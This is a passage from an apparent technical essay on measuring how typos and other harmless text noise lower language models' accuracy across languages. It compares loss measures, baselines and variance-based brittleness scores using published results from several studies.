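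Probability scores can mislead too. Gemma-3-4B's negative log-likelihood hardly rose in the heavy versions, from 1.123 to 1.130, although its accuracy fell by 1.34 points. This score penalises confident mistakes heavily, and on clean text the model's confidence already differed from its accuracy by 24 points on average. Damage lowered its confidence slightly, which probably reduced the penalty for some mistakes and offset the harm elsewhere.

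### Most flips are close calls

More answers changed than the small accuracy losses suggest. In the heavy versions, Gemma-3-4B changed 178 right answers to wrong ones and about 133 wrong answers to right ones, a net loss of 45. In an extreme case described by Tran, swapping easily confused words changed about fifty answers in each model but left each model's accuracy almost unchanged.

Most flips from right to wrong came from the quarter of each model's correct answers with the narrowest margins between the top two options. If the margin made no difference, that quarter would contain about 25% of these flips. In the heavy versions, it contained 63% of them in Gemma-3-4B and between 83% and 94% in the other five models.

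Qwen3-32B shows how large the difference is. It answered about 2,710 clean questions correctly, so each quarter has about 677 answers. Of its 79 flips to a wrong answer, 74 were in the narrowest quarter:

Narrowest quarter: 74 / 677 ≈ 10.9% flipped

Other three quarters: 5 / 2,033 ≈ 0.2% flipped

Part of the explanation is that an answer can flip only if damage lowers the leading option's score, raises a rival's, or both, by enough to erase the lead. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) proves this for image classifiers, and the same reasoning applies to any model that picks the highest score.

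The pattern also appears in English and with changes other than typos. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, reworded English exam questions and tested how well the clean margin alone predicted which of Qwen3-32B's correct answers would flip. An answer that flipped had a narrower margin than one that did not in about 87% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. *When Irrelevant Text Matters* (2026) also found that flips were concentrated among answers with narrow margins when models that read images and text received irrelevant text.

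Yu and colleagues also deleted the damaged words to test how much the models still used them. Over all questions, heavy damage reduced the right answer's lead in log probability by 0.10 to 0.22, and deleting the same words reduced it by a further 0.31 to 0.85. By this measure, the damaged words kept 73% to 80% of their effect on that lead.

On the questions whose answers flipped, however, the two smaller Gemma models did better with the words deleted than with them damaged. Some typos may mislead a model instead of just hiding information. But these questions were selected because the models had done badly on the damaged version, so chance probably exaggerates the effect.

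### When a model is less sure of a whole language

The French flip rates give an idea of how much narrower margins could add to the loss in another language. Suppose that half of Qwen3-32B's correct answers in that language were as insecure as the narrowest quarter in French, and that the flip rates within each group stayed the same:

French: 0.25 × 10.9% + 0.75 × 0.2% ≈ 2.9% of correct answers flip

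Other language: 0.50 × 10.9% + 0.50 × 0.2% ≈ 5.6% of correct answers flip

The share of correct answers lost almost doubles only because the language is harder for the model, which is no worse at reading damaged text. The accuracy loss would probably grow by less, because a less confident model also gives more wrong answers that a small disturbance can correct.

Some models are less confident outside English, but others are not. *Beyond the Final Layer* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on four-option exam questions. Its average confidence in its correct answers was 68% in English and 38% in the other languages. An answer with a probability of 68% leads the next option by at least 36 points, since the other three share the remaining 32%, while an answer with 38% leads by at most 17 points. Smaller margins are therefore likely to explain a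 good part of any extra loss this model shows outside English. Aya, a model built for many languages, was about equally confident in English and in the other languages, and overconfident in both.

In *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found a pattern between these two extremes. They tested 25 models, fine-tuned to choose between options, on the same questions in 14 languages. Outside English, accuracy fell by 3.5 points on average and confidence by only 1.8. In Tamil, they fell by 7.8 and 5.0 points. Researchers therefore cannot tell from lower clean accuracy alone how much narrower the margins are, and have to measure them for each model and language.

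Once evaluators have the margins, they can compare how often noise flips correct answers with similar margins in each language. If the gap between languages disappears, narrower margins explain it. Any remaining gap could come from heavier damage, lost meaning or brittleness. The comparison is approximate because a 20-point margin may not be equally secure in every language. If a model is overconfident in Hindi, such a margin may be easier to overturn there than in English, and some of the language difficulty would still look like brittleness.

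## One set of results under four measures of loss

Margins show how close a model was to giving a different answer on clean text, but few studies publish the probabilities needed to calculate them. Most report only two accuracies per language, one on clean text and one on damaged text. Several reasonable measures of loss can be calculated from these two accuracies, and they sometimes rank the same languages differently.

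In the formulas below, *a* is clean accuracy, *b* is accuracy on damaged text and *c* is the chance level, all written as fractions.

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Absolute loss | *a* − *b* |
| Relative loss | (*a* − *b*) / *a* |
| Chance-corrected loss | (*a* − *b*) / (*a* − *c*) |
| Log-odds loss | ln(*a* / (1 − *a*)) − ln(*b* / (1 − *b*)) |

The odds of a right answer are the number of right answers for each wrong one. At 80% accuracy they are 4 to 1, and at 75% they are 3 to 1, so a fall from 80% to 75% is a log-odds loss of ln(4/3) ≈ 0.29. A fall from 95% to 90% is also 5 points, but it cuts the odds from 19 to 1 down to 9 to 1, a log-odds loss of 0.75.

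### English and Hindi in the largest mT5 model

The XNLI results that Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues published for mT5-13B, with errors from Wikipedia, include a pair of languages whose order depends on the measure. Guessing on this test would give 33.3%. For English, the four losses are:

Absolute: 91.28 − 86.03 = 5.25 points

Relative: 5.25 / 91.28 ≈ 5.8%

Chance-corrected: 5.25 / (91.28 − 33.33) ≈ 9.1%

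Log-odds: ln(91.28 / 8.72) − ln(86.03 / 13.97) ≈ 0.53

The same calculations for all six languages give:

| Language | Clean | Damaged | Absolute | Relative | Chance-corrected | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 91.28 | 86.03 | 5.25 | 5.8% | 9.1% | 0.53 |
| Hindi | 84.33 | 79.22 | 5.11 | 6.1% | 10.0% | 0.34 |
| German | 87.23 | 82.87 | 4.36 | 5.0% | 8.1% | 0.35 |
| Spanish | 88.12 | 83.91 | 4.21 | 4.8% | 7.7% | 0.35 |
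| French | 87.29 | 83.43 | 3.86 | 4.4% | 7.2% | 0.31 |
| Turkish | 85.25 | 81.84 | 3.41 | 4.0% | 6.6% | 0.25 |

English has the largest absolute and log-odds losses, while Hindi has the largest relative and chance-corrected losses. Hindi's log-odds loss is level with those of German and Spanish. Turkish has the smallest loss on every measure.

The model loses almost the same number of points in English and Hindi, so which language ranks as more robust depends on what the loss is compared with. The model starts with more right answers in English, so the loss is a smaller share of them. It also starts with fewer wrong answers in English, so a similar number of new mistakes increases wrong answers by 60%, compared with 33% in Hindi.

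The table makes the four measures look more evenly split than they are. With the flip rates assumed earlier for this model (8% of answers going from right to wrong and 3% from wrong to right), the gap between the two languages is less than one standard error for absolute, relative and chance-corrected loss, but about three for log-odds loss. A careful reader would therefore conclude from any of the first three measures that the two losses are about equal, and from log-odds loss that the English loss is clearly larger.

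Logistic regression, the standard statistical model for right and wrong answers, works in log-odds, so using it to analyse such results means choosing that measure. A difference between two effects can be significant in log-odds but not in probabilities, or the reverse, as UCLA OARC's *deciphering interactions in logistic regression* notes.

None of these losses takes account of the fact that the English text contained more typos than the Hindi.

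### What each measure assumes

Absolute loss is the right measure for someone who wants to know how many more mistakes users will see. By this measure, typos do about equal harm in English and Hindi, causing roughly five extra wrong answers per hundred questions in each. Using absolute loss to measure brittleness assumes that a point is equally easy to lose at any level of accuracy.

Relative loss is the net drop in right answers under noise, divided by the number of right answers without noise. It is the natural measure if noise puts every right answer at the same risk. In radioactive decay, for example, a large lump of a material loses more atoms per year than a small one, although both decay at the same rate. The psychologist Geoffrey Loftus used this comparison, described in the review *Measuring forgetting*, to argue that people who start with different amounts of knowledge may forget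 at the same rate even if their scores fall by different amounts.

A weakness of relative loss is that it counts lucky guesses as knowledge. Chance-corrected loss removes them by assuming that a model knows the answers to some questions and guesses blindly on the rest. If it knows a share *k*, its accuracy is *k* + (1 − *k*)*c*, so

*k* = (*a* − *c*) / (1 − *c*)

By this formula, *k*, the share of questions that mT5-13B answers correctly without guessing, is 86.9% on clean English text and 79.0% on damaged English text. In Hindi, it is 76.5% and 68.8%. Chance-corrected loss is the fall in *k* as a share of its clean value. But models rarely guess evenly, and the correction would be wrong for a model that favours one option, as RoBERTa-wwm did on the noisy Chinese bank questions.

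Log-odds loss is the natural measure if noise shifts every answer towards a mistake by the same amount. A model with 91% accuracy then has fewer correct answers that are close to becoming wrong than one with 84%, so the same shift should make fewer of them wrong. The shift that lowered mT5-13B's accuracy by 5.1 points in Hindi would have lowered it by only 3.2 points in English. The actual English loss was 5.25 points, so English looks worse on this measure.

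For measuring brittleness, the French results support this last assumption over the idea that all right answers are equally at risk, since most flips came from the answers with the narrowest margins. But log-odds loss still assumes a particular spread of secure and insecure answers, and the real spread may differ between languages. It also does not account for guessing. Replacing the odds with (*a* − *c*) / (1 − *a*) corrects for this, and English still loses more (0.57 against 0.39).

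Researchers with results from many models can instead estimate how loss usually varies with clean accuracy.

### Differences that depend on the scale

Psychologists have argued about this problem for decades, mostly in research on memory. In *On interpretation of interactions*, Loftus (1978) imagined an experiment in which people recall material after 5 or 20 seconds, under two conditions. Recall falls more in one condition than in the other, but whether people also forget faster there depends on how the quality of a memory relates to the probability of recalling it. Loftus drew four possible curves for this relation. With two of them, people forgot faster in the condition where recall fell more. With the third, the rates of forgetting were equal, and with the fourth, people forgot faster in the other condition.

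Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, give the example of a 100 km journey, on which speeding up from 40 to 50 km/h saves 30 minutes but speeding up from 60 to 70 km/h saves only about 14. Whether the two increases are equal depends on whether they are measured in kilometres per hour or in minutes saved, and both measures are valid.

An interaction is a difference between two differences. Stretching some parts of the scale and squeezing others, without changing the order of the scores, can remove an interaction unless the lines plotting the scores cross. In a comparison of two languages, the lines cross if the language with the higher score on clean text has the lower score on damaged text.

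This happened with mBERT, which fell from 82.55 to 71.94 in English and from 78.24 to 72.51 in German. English started above German and finished below it, so its fall spans the whole German fall and must be larger on any scale that keeps the scores in order. But the final gap is only 0.57 points, or 29 questions out of 5,010, which could be chance. The clearest crossing is in the 580-million-parameter mT5, which fell from 84.45 to 74.25 in English and from 80.38 to 75.55 in French. Even there, the final gap of 1.3 points is only about one and a half standard errors if the two languages are treated as separate samples.

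The lines can also cross when noise lowers the score in one language and raises it in another. Gemma's English score rose with typos while its Russian score fell, and no change of scale could remove that contrast. But the English rise was probably due to chance, so this crossing is weak evidence that typos affect the two languages in opposite directions.

A result can still be convincing without a crossing. mBERT's English and Hindi lines do not cross, but English loses much more on all four measures:

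| mBERT | Clean | Damaged | Absolute | Relative | Chance-corrected | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 82.55 | 71.94 | 10.61 | 12.9% | 21.6% | 0.61 |
| Hindi | 69.90 | 66.93 | 2.97 | 4.2% | 8.1% | 0.14 |

These losses would be equal only on a scale where a point at around 68% accuracy is worth 3.6 times as much as a point at around 77%. Such a scale would be hard to justify, so the difference in loss is real, although the heavier noise in English explains part of it. mT5-13B is the only one of the eight models tested in Hindi for which the order of English and Hindi depends on the measure.

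Researchers often overlook this problem. Wagenmakers and colleagues classified 66 interactions from one year of a psychology journal and found that a change of scale could remove all but four. When they showed 100 psychology students and academics a graph of a removable interaction, only four people recognised that it was removable. It is sensible to repeat the analysis on several plausible scales, as the study *Behavioral measures of attention and cognitive control* did with response times. If the ranking of two languages changes between reasonable measures, we cannot tell from the data which is more fragile.

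### Floors and ceilings

The choice of measure matters most near the ends of the scale. Models near chance have little accuracy to lose, and the same is true of people with very low scores. In the memory study *Rate of forgetting is independent of initial degree of learning*, nine of the 20 participants in the least-practiced group scored zero after a week, which could have hidden faster forgetting.

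The Bengali results of Zhao and colleagues show how a floor, the score expected from guessing, can change a ranking of models. OLMo had the smallest relative loss at a typo rate of 10%, but it also had by far the lowest clean score. The Bengali average covers two four-option tests, where guessing scores 25%, and mathematics and translation, where it scores close to zero. If all four tasks count equally, the floor is about 12.5.

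| Model family | Clean | Damaged | Relative loss | Loss as a share of the score above 12.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 47.3 | 42.3 | 10.6% | 14% |
| Qwen | 38.3 | 31.6 | 17.5% | 26% |
| OLMo | 20.3 | 19.1 | 5.9% | 15% |

OLMo looks almost twice as robust as Gemma by relative loss, but about equally robust once the floor is subtracted.

The correction becomes unreliable when a score is very close to the floor. Suppose a model answers 36% of 1,000 XNLI questions correctly, 2.7 points above the floor of 33.3%, and loses 1 point to typos. Its chance-corrected loss is 1 / 2.7, or 37%. But the clean accuracy has a standard error of 1.5 points, so the model may be doing no better than chance even without typos. No formula can make such a comparison reliable, so it is better to leave the language out or use an easier test.

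Log-odds loss is the least stable of the four measures when accuracy is near 100%. On SNIPS, noise raised mT5-13B's mistakes in English from 10 to 18. The absolute loss is only about 0.6 points, but the log-odds loss is 0.59, slightly more than on XNLI. One fewer mistake on the clean requests would have raised the log-odds loss to 0.70, and no mistakes on them would have made it infinite. Testing on harder questions, or scoring the probabilities of the answers, would give a steadier measure.

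### Translation scores

Translation metrics have no chance level, and a one-point difference may not reflect the same difference in quality in two languages. BLEU counts matching words and phrases, so in a language that expresses much of its grammar through word endings, one wrong suffix makes the whole word a mismatch. COMET, a neural network trained to imitate human ratings of translations, may score equally good translations lower in some languages than in others.

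Relative loss does not solve this problem, because zero on these scales is arbitrary. A fall in COMET from 88 to 84 is a relative loss of 4.5%. If an unrelated translation would still score 40, the same fall is 8.3% of the 48 points the model could lose. Researchers could measure this floor in each language by scoring translations of the wrong sentences, although points above the floor might still differ in value.

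In *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?*, Peters and Martins (2024) mostly compare models on the same language pair rather than comparing languages. They translated between English and each of German, French, Korean and Portuguese, damaging between 10% and 100% of the words. They used four kinds of typo: swapped letters, missing letters, doubled letters and letters replaced by those on neighbouring keys. For Korean, they first split each character into the letters a typist would enter.

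COMET takes the source sentence as input along with the translation, so they gave it the clean source. With the noisy source, it might give a good translation a lower score for not matching the garbled sentence.

For each model, they fitted a straight line to the fall in COMET as the share of damaged words rose. The line starts at the clean score, and its slope is the estimated number of points lost if every word is damaged. These are the results for swapped letters, from English into French:

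| Model | Clean COMET | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| OPUS, a small model trained on one language pair | 87.7 | −71.0 |
| NLLB, trained on 202 languages | 88.1 | −21.8 |
| Tower, a language model adapted for translation | 88.8 | −18.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 88.8 | −4.5 |

All four models are now old, but their results show that models with nearly equal clean scores can lose very different amounts under noise. Differences in units cannot explain this, because the languages, sentences and metric are the same for every model.

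One slope is easier to compare than ten separate losses, but it mostly reflects extreme noise. If the noise rates rise in steps of ten percentage points, the four highest, from 70% to 100%, have 76% of the influence on the slope. Peters and Martins cite an estimate that only about 2% of English words in a collection of Reddit posts are misspelled. A model that performs well with a few typos but badly with many would get a poor slope, even if ordinary users never noticed a problem. Reporting the loss at a low noise rate as well would keep the slope from misleading readers.

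Their results also show that the effect of translation direction differs between models. For swapped letters, Tower has slopes of −19.4 from English into German and −28.5 from German into English. This matches the finding by Zhao and colleagues that Gemma lost less when translating from English than into it. NLLB shows the opposite pattern, with slopes of −22.5 and −18.2. If COMET simply had a larger scale for English output, both models would appear to lose more when translating into English, so at least part of the difference must come from the models.

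Another test used real social media posts that annotators had corrected. It had no reference translations, so the researchers compared each model's translation of the original post with its translation of the corrected one. Tower's estimated quality fell less than NLLB's in all four translation directions, but NLLB's wording changed less in three of them. A model can reword a translation without making it worse, so the amount of rewording is a poor measure of lost quality.

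### Dividing by a reference model

Researchers who test image recognition have a different way to compare unequal kinds of damage. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, introduced ImageNet-C, a set of photographs spoiled in 15 ways, such as blur, fog and digital noise, each at five strengths. Some kinds of damage hide more of the picture than others, so they divide a model's errors by those of AlexNet, an older model, on the same images:

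Corruption error = model's errors / AlexNet's errors

Relative corruption error = model's increase in errors / AlexNet's increase in errors

Corruption error and relative corruption error both add up the errors over the five strengths of corruption. The final score is an average over the 15 kinds of corruption, scaled so that AlexNet scores 100. ResNet-50, a more accurate model, scored 76.7 on corruption error and 105.0 on relative corruption error. It made far fewer mistakes than AlexNet on corrupted images, but mainly because it made fewer on clean images, and its accuracy fell slightly more than AlexNet's.

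The choice of reference model also determines how much each kind of damage counts. *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021) lists AlexNet's error rate as 89% with Gaussian noise (random speckling) and 56% with changed brightness. One extra mistake on brightness therefore adds about 1.6 times as much to the corruption error as one on Gaussian noise. For relative corruption error the factor is about 3.5, because brightness raised AlexNet's errors much less than Gaussian noise did. Reporting the plain average error as well, as *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) does, shows the result without these weights.

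The same method could compare languages, with a reference model run on the same damaged text. Some of the effect of unequal typo rates would cancel out, but the result depends heavily on which reference model is used. The table divides mT5-13B's absolute loss on XNLI by the loss of each of three other models from the same study.

| Reference model | English | Hindi | Hindi / English |
|---|---|---|---|
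| mBERT | 0.49 | 1.72 | 3.5 |
| mT5, 300 million parameters | 0.65 | 2.68 | 4.1 |
| mT5, 3 billion parameters | 0.75 | 1.23 | 1.6 |

mT5-13B looks more fragile in Hindi than in English whichever reference model is used, but the ratio ranges from 1.6 to 4.1. The ratio is largest when the reference is the smallest mT5 model, because that model lost only 1.91 points in Hindi. Its clean accuracy in Hindi was 63.8%, so it had less accuracy to lose, and dividing by its small loss makes any better model look fragile.

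These ratios are best read as a measure of progress. mT5-13B loses less accuracy than all three references in English and more than all three in Hindi. Human readers would be a better reference for finding out in which language the model reads damaged text less well, because their losses would show how much meaning the typos removed in each language.

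## Does robustness simply follow accuracy? Two studies that disagree

Each measure of loss adjusts for clean accuracy differently, but all assume that some brittleness remains after the adjustment. One group of researchers argues that little remains, because robustness comes mainly from being good at the task. If that also holds between languages, a model that reads noisy Hindi badly mostly needs to get better at Hindi. Another group finds that accuracy predicts robustness poorly, and measures the two separately.

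### Consistency over 24 versions of a question

Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, tested nine open models on 100 items from each of six English datasets. The easiest was IMDB, in which a model decides whether a film review is positive, and the hardest was GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Each model saw every item in 24 versions, which combined:

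- two wordings of the prompt
- two or four solved examples
- two temperatures (a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next token)
- three kinds of formatting: normal, with the spaces replaced by another character such as a tab, or with a random string at the start and end

None of the versions contained typos.

The researchers counted a model as consistent on an item if all 24 answers were the same, whether right or wrong. They plotted consistency against accuracy for 54 model-dataset pairs. The best-fitting line has a slope of 1.05, so a pair with 10 points more accuracy has about 10.5 points more consistency. Accuracy explains 92.4% of the variance in consistency. The researchers conclude that robustness emerges once a model masters a task, and that measuring it separately may deserve less effort.

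However, accuracy varies mostly between datasets. Average accuracy ranges from 97% on IMDB to 45% on GPQA, while the nine models are within 2 points of each other on IMDB. The strong fit is therefore mainly due to models being more consistent on easy datasets than on hard ones. It is weaker evidence that two models with the same accuracy on the same dataset will be equally consistent.

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues' own results include an exception to the idea that robustness follows accuracy. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b differ by 1 point in accuracy, but the larger model was consistent on 78% of items and the smaller one on 56%. This 22-point gap in consistency is more than three standard errors, even with only 100 items. On MMLU, a 6-point gap in accuracy came with a 40-point gap in consistency. On IMDB, consistency ranged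 from 81% to 94%, so the least consistent model gave inconsistent answers on about three times as many reviews as the most consistent one.

Gaps like these are compatible with a fit of 92.4%. If consistency had a standard deviation of 30 points across the 54 pairs, the typical distance from the line would be

30 × √(1 − 0.924) ≈ 8 points

The researchers also reanalysed ToRR, a collection of ten tests in which models answer questions about tables. Accuracy and robustness have a correlation of 0.91 across its datasets. Within a single dataset, the correlation across 14 models varies. It is 0.98 on WikiTableQuestions (calculated from the published scores), where most models score above 80%, but −0.11 on FinQA, where none scores above 47%.

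The negative correlation is largely due to one model, Llama 3.1 8B, which solved only 4% of the FinQA items but had the highest robustness score. This happened because ToRR measures robustness by how much a model's score on an item varies, and a model that always fails gets the same score every time. Without this model, the correlation on FinQA is 0.61.

### Why the random baseline is easy to beat

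High accuracy produces some consistency automatically, so Ashury-Tahan and colleagues compare each model with a random baseline. They assume that each of the 24 answers is right with a probability equal to the model's accuracy, independently of the others. A model with 95% accuracy would then get all 24 versions of an item right with a probability of

0.95²⁴ ≈ 29%

On IMDB, this baseline is between 33% and 54%, far below the actual 81% to 94%. The baseline is practically zero when accuracy is below about 80%. The models score above it on every dataset, which the researchers take as a sign of robustness beyond chance.

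But the baseline treats all items as equally hard, and any real difference in difficulty raises consistency above it. Suppose a model answers half of the items correctly every time and the other half with a probability of 90%. Its accuracy is still 95%, but the expected share of items with 24 right answers is

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.9²⁴ ≈ 54%

That is almost twice the baseline, although the model's answers to the harder half are as random as before. Every test has some items that are easier than others, so beating the baseline is weak evidence of robustness. A better baseline would come from asking the model each question 24 times in the same version and measuring how often its answers contradict each other.

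### Typo losses in eight models

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) changed the questions in six English multiple-choice tests by adding typos, dropping small words, merging or splitting words, paraphrasing the prompt, and padding it with quotation marks or blank lines. It reports that these changes lower accuracy in every model tested, and concludes that robustness can't be inferred from average performance.

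The table shows average results for typos, with no solved examples in the prompt. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning. Newer models have since superseded both commercial models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with typos | Absolute loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | 74.4% | 4.3 |
| GPT-5 | 74.0% | 64.7% | 9.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.5% | 74.0% | 7.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.5% | 70.0% | 8.5 |
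| Qwen3-4B | 75.7% | 66.4% | 9.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4% | 58.9% | 7.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.7% | 57.6% | 7.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5% | 34.2% | 9.3 |

GPT-5 loses as many points under noise as Llama 3.1 8B, although its clean accuracy is 30 points higher. Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen3-8B have almost the same clean accuracy, but Qwen3-8B loses twice as much.

Across the eight models in the table, those with higher clean accuracy also tend to score higher on text with typos. Clean accuracy explains 98% of the variance in accuracy with typos, but only 11% of the variance in absolute loss, the number of points a model loses. When loss is corrected for a chance level of 25%, clean accuracy explains 85% of its variance, although this falls to about a third without Llama 3.1 8B.

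The test may overstate the losses because the scoring program accepts an answer only inside a special tag, so a model can lose points for its formatting. With padded prompts and solved examples, Llama 3.1 8B scored as low as 11%, far below chance, so wrong answers alone can't explain its score.

The noise was also heavy, since each word had a 50% chance of receiving a typo. GPT-5, acting as a judge, found that only 5 of 2,400 changed questions had lost information needed for the answer. Human annotators agreed with the judge in 94% of cases. As the judge rejected almost nothing, most of the disagreements were probably questions that the annotators considered spoiled. If 6% of questions became pure guesswork, Claude Opus 4.5 would lose about 3 points for that reason alone:

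0.06 × (78.6 − 25) ≈ 3.2 points

The 6% is an average over typos and three other kinds of change, so the figure for typos may be higher or lower.

### Splitting the variance in right and wrong answers

Romanou and colleagues also propose a way to separate sensitivity to wording from item difficulty. Suppose a model answers several versions of each item, and each answer is scored 1 if right and 0 if wrong. Let *p* be the share of versions of one item that the model gets right, and let *a* be the average of *p* over all items, which is the model's overall accuracy.

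Scores of 0 and 1 with an average of *a* have a variance of *a*(1 − *a*). By the same rule, the scores for a single item have a variance of *p*(1 − *p*). The total variance then splits into two parts:

Between items: mean(*p*²) − *a*²

Within items: mean(*p*(1 − *p*)) = *a* − mean(*p*²)

Total: *a* − *a*² = *a*(1 − *a*)

The between-item part measures difficulty, since it is large when the model gets some items right in every version and others wrong in every version. The within-item part measures sensitivity to wording. An item adds nothing to it if the model is always right or always wrong, and adds the most (0.25) if the model is right half the time. The brittleness score is the within-item part divided by the total.

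Accuracy fixes the total but not how it splits. At 80% accuracy the total is 0.16, and the brittleness score can be anything from 0 to 1:

| How the model reaches 80% | Within-item variance | Brittleness score |
|---|---|---|
| Always right on 80% of items, always wrong on 20% | 0 | 0 |
| Always right on 60% of items, right half the time on 40% | 0.10 | 0.63 |
| Right in 80% of versions of every item | 0.16 | 1 |

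The score is a share, so it can be misleading when models differ in accuracy. In this invented example, the more accurate model has the higher brittleness score, although its answers change much less often:

| | Model with 98% accuracy | Model with 60% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Items always right | 96% | 50% |
| Items right half the time | 4% | 20% |
| Items always wrong | 0% | 30% |
| Total variance | 0.0196 | 0.24 |
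| Within-item variance | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Brittleness score | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Chance that one of two versions is right and the other wrong | 2% | 10% |

The last row is twice the within-item variance because either version can be the one the model gets right. It is the easiest figure here to interpret, and any comparison of brittleness scores should include it or the raw variance.

Changes to the prompt account for about half of the variance in most of the open models and more than a quarter in Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. Without the raw variances, these shares can't show which model's answers changed most often.

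The same problem affects the comparison of tests. MMLU and GPQA have brittleness scores above 0.5, which the researchers attribute to saturation: models have mastered the content and differ mainly in how they handle the wording. This is doubtful for GPQA, on which Llama 3.3 70B scored only 46% when Ashury-Tahan and colleagues tested it. A model that guesses at random among four options has a *p* of 25% on every item, which gives a brittleness score of 1. A high score may therefore come from near-mastery or from guessing. The raw variance can be used to distinguish them, since it is close to 0 for a model near mastery and about 0.19 for one that guesses.

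Within-item variance also doesn't measure direction, so a prompt change that corrects an answer counts as much as one that makes one wrong. The researchers acknowledge that harsher changes to the prompt raise the brittleness score. Scores for two languages are therefore comparable only if the changes are equally severe.

### What a clean rerun adds

Some of the variation within an item comes from randomness in the model's output, not from the wording. Romanou and colleagues show that variance arises between items, between versions of an item, and between runs of the same version. They ran each version only once, so they cannot separate the last two and describe their estimate of prompt sensitivity as an upper bound.

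Suppose a model gets 12 of 15 versions of an item right. It may always fail on three particular wordings, or it may have an 80% chance of success on any wording. Running each version only once can't show which is true.

The same problem affects the link between accuracy and consistency. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues' 24 versions included two temperatures, both above zero, so some of the inconsistency comes from random sampling. Random sampling changes more answers on items where a model is unsure, and hard datasets have more of these items. Accuracy and consistency would therefore be correlated even if the wording made no difference.

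Researchers can measure run-to-run variation by running the undamaged text twice. If 6% of answers change between right and wrong across the two clean runs, a 6% change between clean and damaged text is no evidence that typos had an effect.

Running the damaged text twice as well gives an exact correction. Let *p* now be the probability that the model answers a clean item correctly, and *q* the probability for the damaged version. The chance that two runs disagree about whether the answer is right is:

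Clean and clean: 2*p*(1 − *p*)

Damaged and damaged: 2*q*(1 − *q*)

Clean and damaged: *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*)

Subtracting the average of the first two lines from the third leaves (*p* − *q*)², which is zero if the typos do not change the model's chance of success, however random its output is. Suppose 10% of items change between clean and damaged text, 6% between the clean runs and 8% between the damaged runs. The excess is 10% − 7% = 3%. Typos would produce this excess if they made 3% of items go from always right to always wrong, or if they lowered the chance of success by 50 percentage points on 12% of items.

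Random output affects the clean and damaged scores alike, so it makes the average loss less precise without biasing it. It does bias flip rates, which it can only raise, and consistency scores, which it can only lower.

### Why testing only right answers exaggerates fragility

Many studies keep only the items that a model answered correctly on clean text, then count how many it gets wrong when noise is added. This filter seems sensible because it removes errors that noise didn't cause, but a single correct answer may have been lucky.

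Suppose a model has a 70% chance of answering each of 1,000 items correctly. It gets about 700 right in the first run. In a second run on the same clean text, it gets about 210 of those 700 wrong and about 210 of the other 300 right, so its accuracy stays at about 70%. A study that followed only the 700 right answers would report a flip rate of about 30%, even though the text had no added typos.

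This bias is larger where a model is less sure of its answers, so it can create a false difference between languages. In the next example, no text is damaged at all:

| | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| Items always right | 80% | 50% |
| Items right half the time | 20% | 40% |
| Items always wrong | 0% | 10% |
| Accuracy | 90% | 70% |
| Right answers that turn wrong in a second run | 5.6% | 14.3% |

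Language B seems more than twice as fragile only because more of its right answers were lucky. Scoring all items would fix this, as would selecting items with one clean run and taking the clean score from another. With the second method, the selected items in language B would start at 86% instead of 100%, and only a drop below 86% would count as damage.

Removing the randomness from a model's output solves only part of the problem. A model that always gives its most probable answer will repeat its answers exactly when rerun on the same clean input, but it may have picked the right option by a tiny margin, and such answers flip most easily. A harmless change, such as adding a space at the end of the question, would show how many right answers are this fragile.

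### Similar accuracy with unequal losses

*Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* provides one of the clearest cases against a simple link between accuracy and robustness. Its typo test had 41 models sort 500 voice assistant requests into 60 purposes.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Loss from typos | Accuracy with typos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 71.8% | 11.7 | 60.1% |
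| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 62.4% | 1.3 | 61.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 64.2% | 6.9 | 57.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 51.8% | 25.9 | 25.9% |

The ninefold gap between the two Qwen models is too large to come from the choice of requests. Random output is also an unlikely cause, because the models always picked the most probable next token. The requests were probably already in lowercase, so the test that converted them to lowercase was something like a rerun without added noise, and it changed the accuracy of the 28 better models by 0.0 points.

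Still, the researchers generated only one set of typos, and another set might give a different ratio. The result for the DeepSeek model may also be partly an artefact of the 20-token limit on output, because a smaller model of the same type used all 20 tokens on reasoning before it reached an answer.

Qwen2.5-7B is more robust than Qwen2-7B because typos reduce its accuracy less, but this doesn't make it more useful. The two models are almost equally accurate on text with typos, so someone who expects a lot of typos has little reason to prefer either. Someone who expects clean text would do better with Qwen2-7B.

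Newer models are much more accurate, but they still aren't fully consistent. *Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting the mugs in a picture. The questions form 136 families, each with an original and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

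The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required consistently correct answers across repeated attempts and all the variants in a family, their average fell to 86%. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%.

Part of this fall is arithmetic, since a stricter requirement always lowers the score. If a family counts only when all 16 answers are right (four attempts at four questions), a model with 97% accuracy and randomly scattered mistakes would pass

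0.97¹⁶ ≈ 61% of families

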